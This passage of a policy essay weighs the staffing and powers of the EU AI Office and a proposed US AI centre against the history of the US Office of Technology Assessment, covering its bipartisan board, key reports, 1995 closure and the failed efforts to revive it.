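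Lack of legal power limited the office until August 2026, and a shortage of testers has probably limited it more since. After that date the office could demand access to a model, but it was still building somewhere to test one. Four months is too short a time to judge its enforcement harshly, since a request for information is the normal first step. Its recruitment can be judged more harshly, because the EU passed the Act in 2024 and knew two years ahead when the powers would begin.

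A regulator too small to test models has to rely on paperwork, which burdens safe and dangerous developers alike. That should concern people who worry about overregulation. A small regulator may also look only at the problems in the news. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the EU AI Office should resist putting all its resources into cybersecurity and loss of control at the expense of the other risks the law covers. With about 40 people to cover all of those risks, the office will almost certainly neglect some of them.

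### A technical office for Congress

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had no powers over anyone. Congress created it in 1972 because lawmakers were voting on aircraft, pollution and weapons programmes with little technical advice beyond what the executive branch and interested companies chose to give them. It began work in 1974.

A board of three Democrats and three Republicans from each chamber of Congress governed the office. The board chose the director for a six-year term and decided which studies to start. Most requests for studies came from committee chairs, who could also ask on behalf of the senior member of the other party. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that this structure kept the office neutral. The office had to satisfy committees whose members disagreed with one another, so it would have lost support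 by taking sides.

A typical study took one to two years. The staff first recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, including people from industry, universities and campaign groups. The panel criticised the plan and the drafts but did not have to agree, and the office kept responsibility for the text. After outside review, the board decided whether to release the report. Reports usually set out several options and their likely consequences without recommending one.

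When it closed, the Office of Technology Assessment had 143 full-time staff and an annual budget of $21.9 million. That is more than $45 million in today's money, over four times what Congress gives the American AI centre. The office had produced about 750 reports and other papers.

Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment often cite its 1994 review of the Social Security Administration's plan to replace its computers. They say the review saved $368 million, enough to fund the office for almost 17 years at its final budget. The figure deserves some caution because it came from people defending the office, and the agency might have changed its plans anyway. Still, the office could have been worth its cost even if the true saving was much smaller.

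A 1984 paper on missile defence had a different kind of influence. The physicist Ashton Carter, who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote it and concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. President Reagan had announced his missile defence programme the year before, and Pentagon officials wanted the paper withdrawn. The office asked outside experts to review the paper and did not withdraw it. Congress kept funding the programme, but the paper gave members who doubted the administration's claims an analysis to use in argument.

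### Why Congress stopped the money

Republicans won both chambers in the November 1994 elections after promising smaller government, and they wanted to start with Congress. They cut House committee staff by a third and the budget of Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, by about a quarter. OTA was the only congressional agency they eliminated.

They mainly argued that the office duplicated technical advice Congress could already get from the audit agency, the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and universities. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, thought members could simply talk to scientists. Critics also complained that reports often arrived after Congress had made up its mind. Some Republicans remembered the missile defence papers and thought the office leaned towards the Democrats, who had controlled the House throughout the office's existence.

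Critics fairly complained that the OTA was slow. An 18-month study is of little use for a vote due in six months, although problems such as nuclear waste stay on the agenda for decades. Their complaint that the OTA duplicated other sources of advice was weaker. The Congressional Research Service mostly summarised what others had found, the auditors mostly examined existing programmes, and a university scientist who briefs a member of Congress has no duty to represent the other side. Critics who alleged bias could cite conclusions they disliked more easily than errors, and Republicans held half the seats on the board that approved the reports.

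The office had Republican defenders too. Amo Houghton, a New York congressman who had run the glass company Corning, argued that Congress was cutting off its own source of unbiased knowledge to save a trivial sum. In June 1995 the House voted for his plan to keep a smaller version within the Library of Congress. The Senate did not agree, and the final spending law provided only enough money to close the office, which shut on 29 September.

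The balanced board had kept the office neutral but could not protect its budget, probably in part because many people find a neutral body useful but few will fight for it. The office's closest users were the senior committee members, many of whom had just lost their chairmanships. A body that serves people of every opinion about AI could end up with similarly broad but shallow support.

The 1972 law that established the Office of Technology Assessment did not keep it open. Congress has never repealed that law, so the office still exists legally and could reopen if Congress funded it. The American AI centre could close the same way, because H.R. 9363 would not guarantee it any money either.

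### The long way back

Congress began to rebuild some of this ability in 2002, when it had its audit agency try technology assessment with a study of biometrics for border security. The agency, renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, continued the work on a small scale. In January 2019, more than 23 years after OTA closed, GAO set up a team for science, technology assessment and analytics, which grew to more than 100 people within a few years. GAO has since published several assessments of AI.

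Repeated attempts to revive the original office failed. In 2018 the House rejected an amendment by Mark Takano, a Democrat, that would have given it $2.5 million. The next year, with Democrats in control, the House approved $6 million, but the Senate did not. Congress had asked the National Academy of Public Administration for advice, and in *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019) the academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service instead of reopening OTA.

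The sums were too small for cost to be the real obstacle. Some Republicans still associated the office with bias, and few members gain votes by spending money on advice for themselves. GAO's team had also grown, which made the argument about duplication stronger than it had been in 1995. By then it was no longer only Democrats who wanted the office back. Zach Graves and Kevin Kosar, writing for the free-market R Street Institute in *Bring in the Nerds* (2018), supported reviving it partly so that Congress would depend less on lobbyists and the executive branch.

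GAO's team is a reasonable substitute in some ways. It is harder to close because it belongs to a much larger agency with a secure reputation. But that agency was built for auditing, and the team has no bipartisan board of legislators to choose its subjects and vouch for its fairness.

### Did Congress legislate worse without it?

Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment usually argue from anecdotes. The best known is the 2018 Senate hearing at which one member asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could make money if its users paid nothing, and Zuckerberg explained that it sold advertising. The exchange was embarrassing, but it is poor evidence for the office, because an 18-month report on social media would not necessarily have improved the senator's questions, and members also asked ignorant questions before the office closed in 1995.

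Better evidence would be a law that failed for technical reasons the office would probably have caught. Such cases are very hard to prove, because nobody knows what the office would have studied or whether members would have listened. Congress also lost committee staff and auditors in the same year, so even if the quality of its technical laws clearly declined, it would be unclear which cut caused the decline. It is plausible that closing the office harmed legislation, but nobody has demonstrated it.

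The loss of capacity is much easier to establish than the damage to laws. The reports are still available because archivists and former staff saved them. But the staff dispersed, and Congress lost their working knowledge of how to assemble a fair panel and get a divided board to approve a finished study. Congress saved about $22 million a year, then took over two decades to build a team of similar size.

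A government that closed an AI testing institute would keep much less than the US kept from OTA. Some of OTA's reports remained useful for years, whereas a hacking test can become too easy within months, as UK AISI found with Zero Energy. The testers' relationships with developers and their skill at getting the best performance out of a model would fade nearly as fast. But a testing institute would probably be quicker to replace than OTA, at least if ministers were frightened, since Britain assembled its first team within months in 2023.
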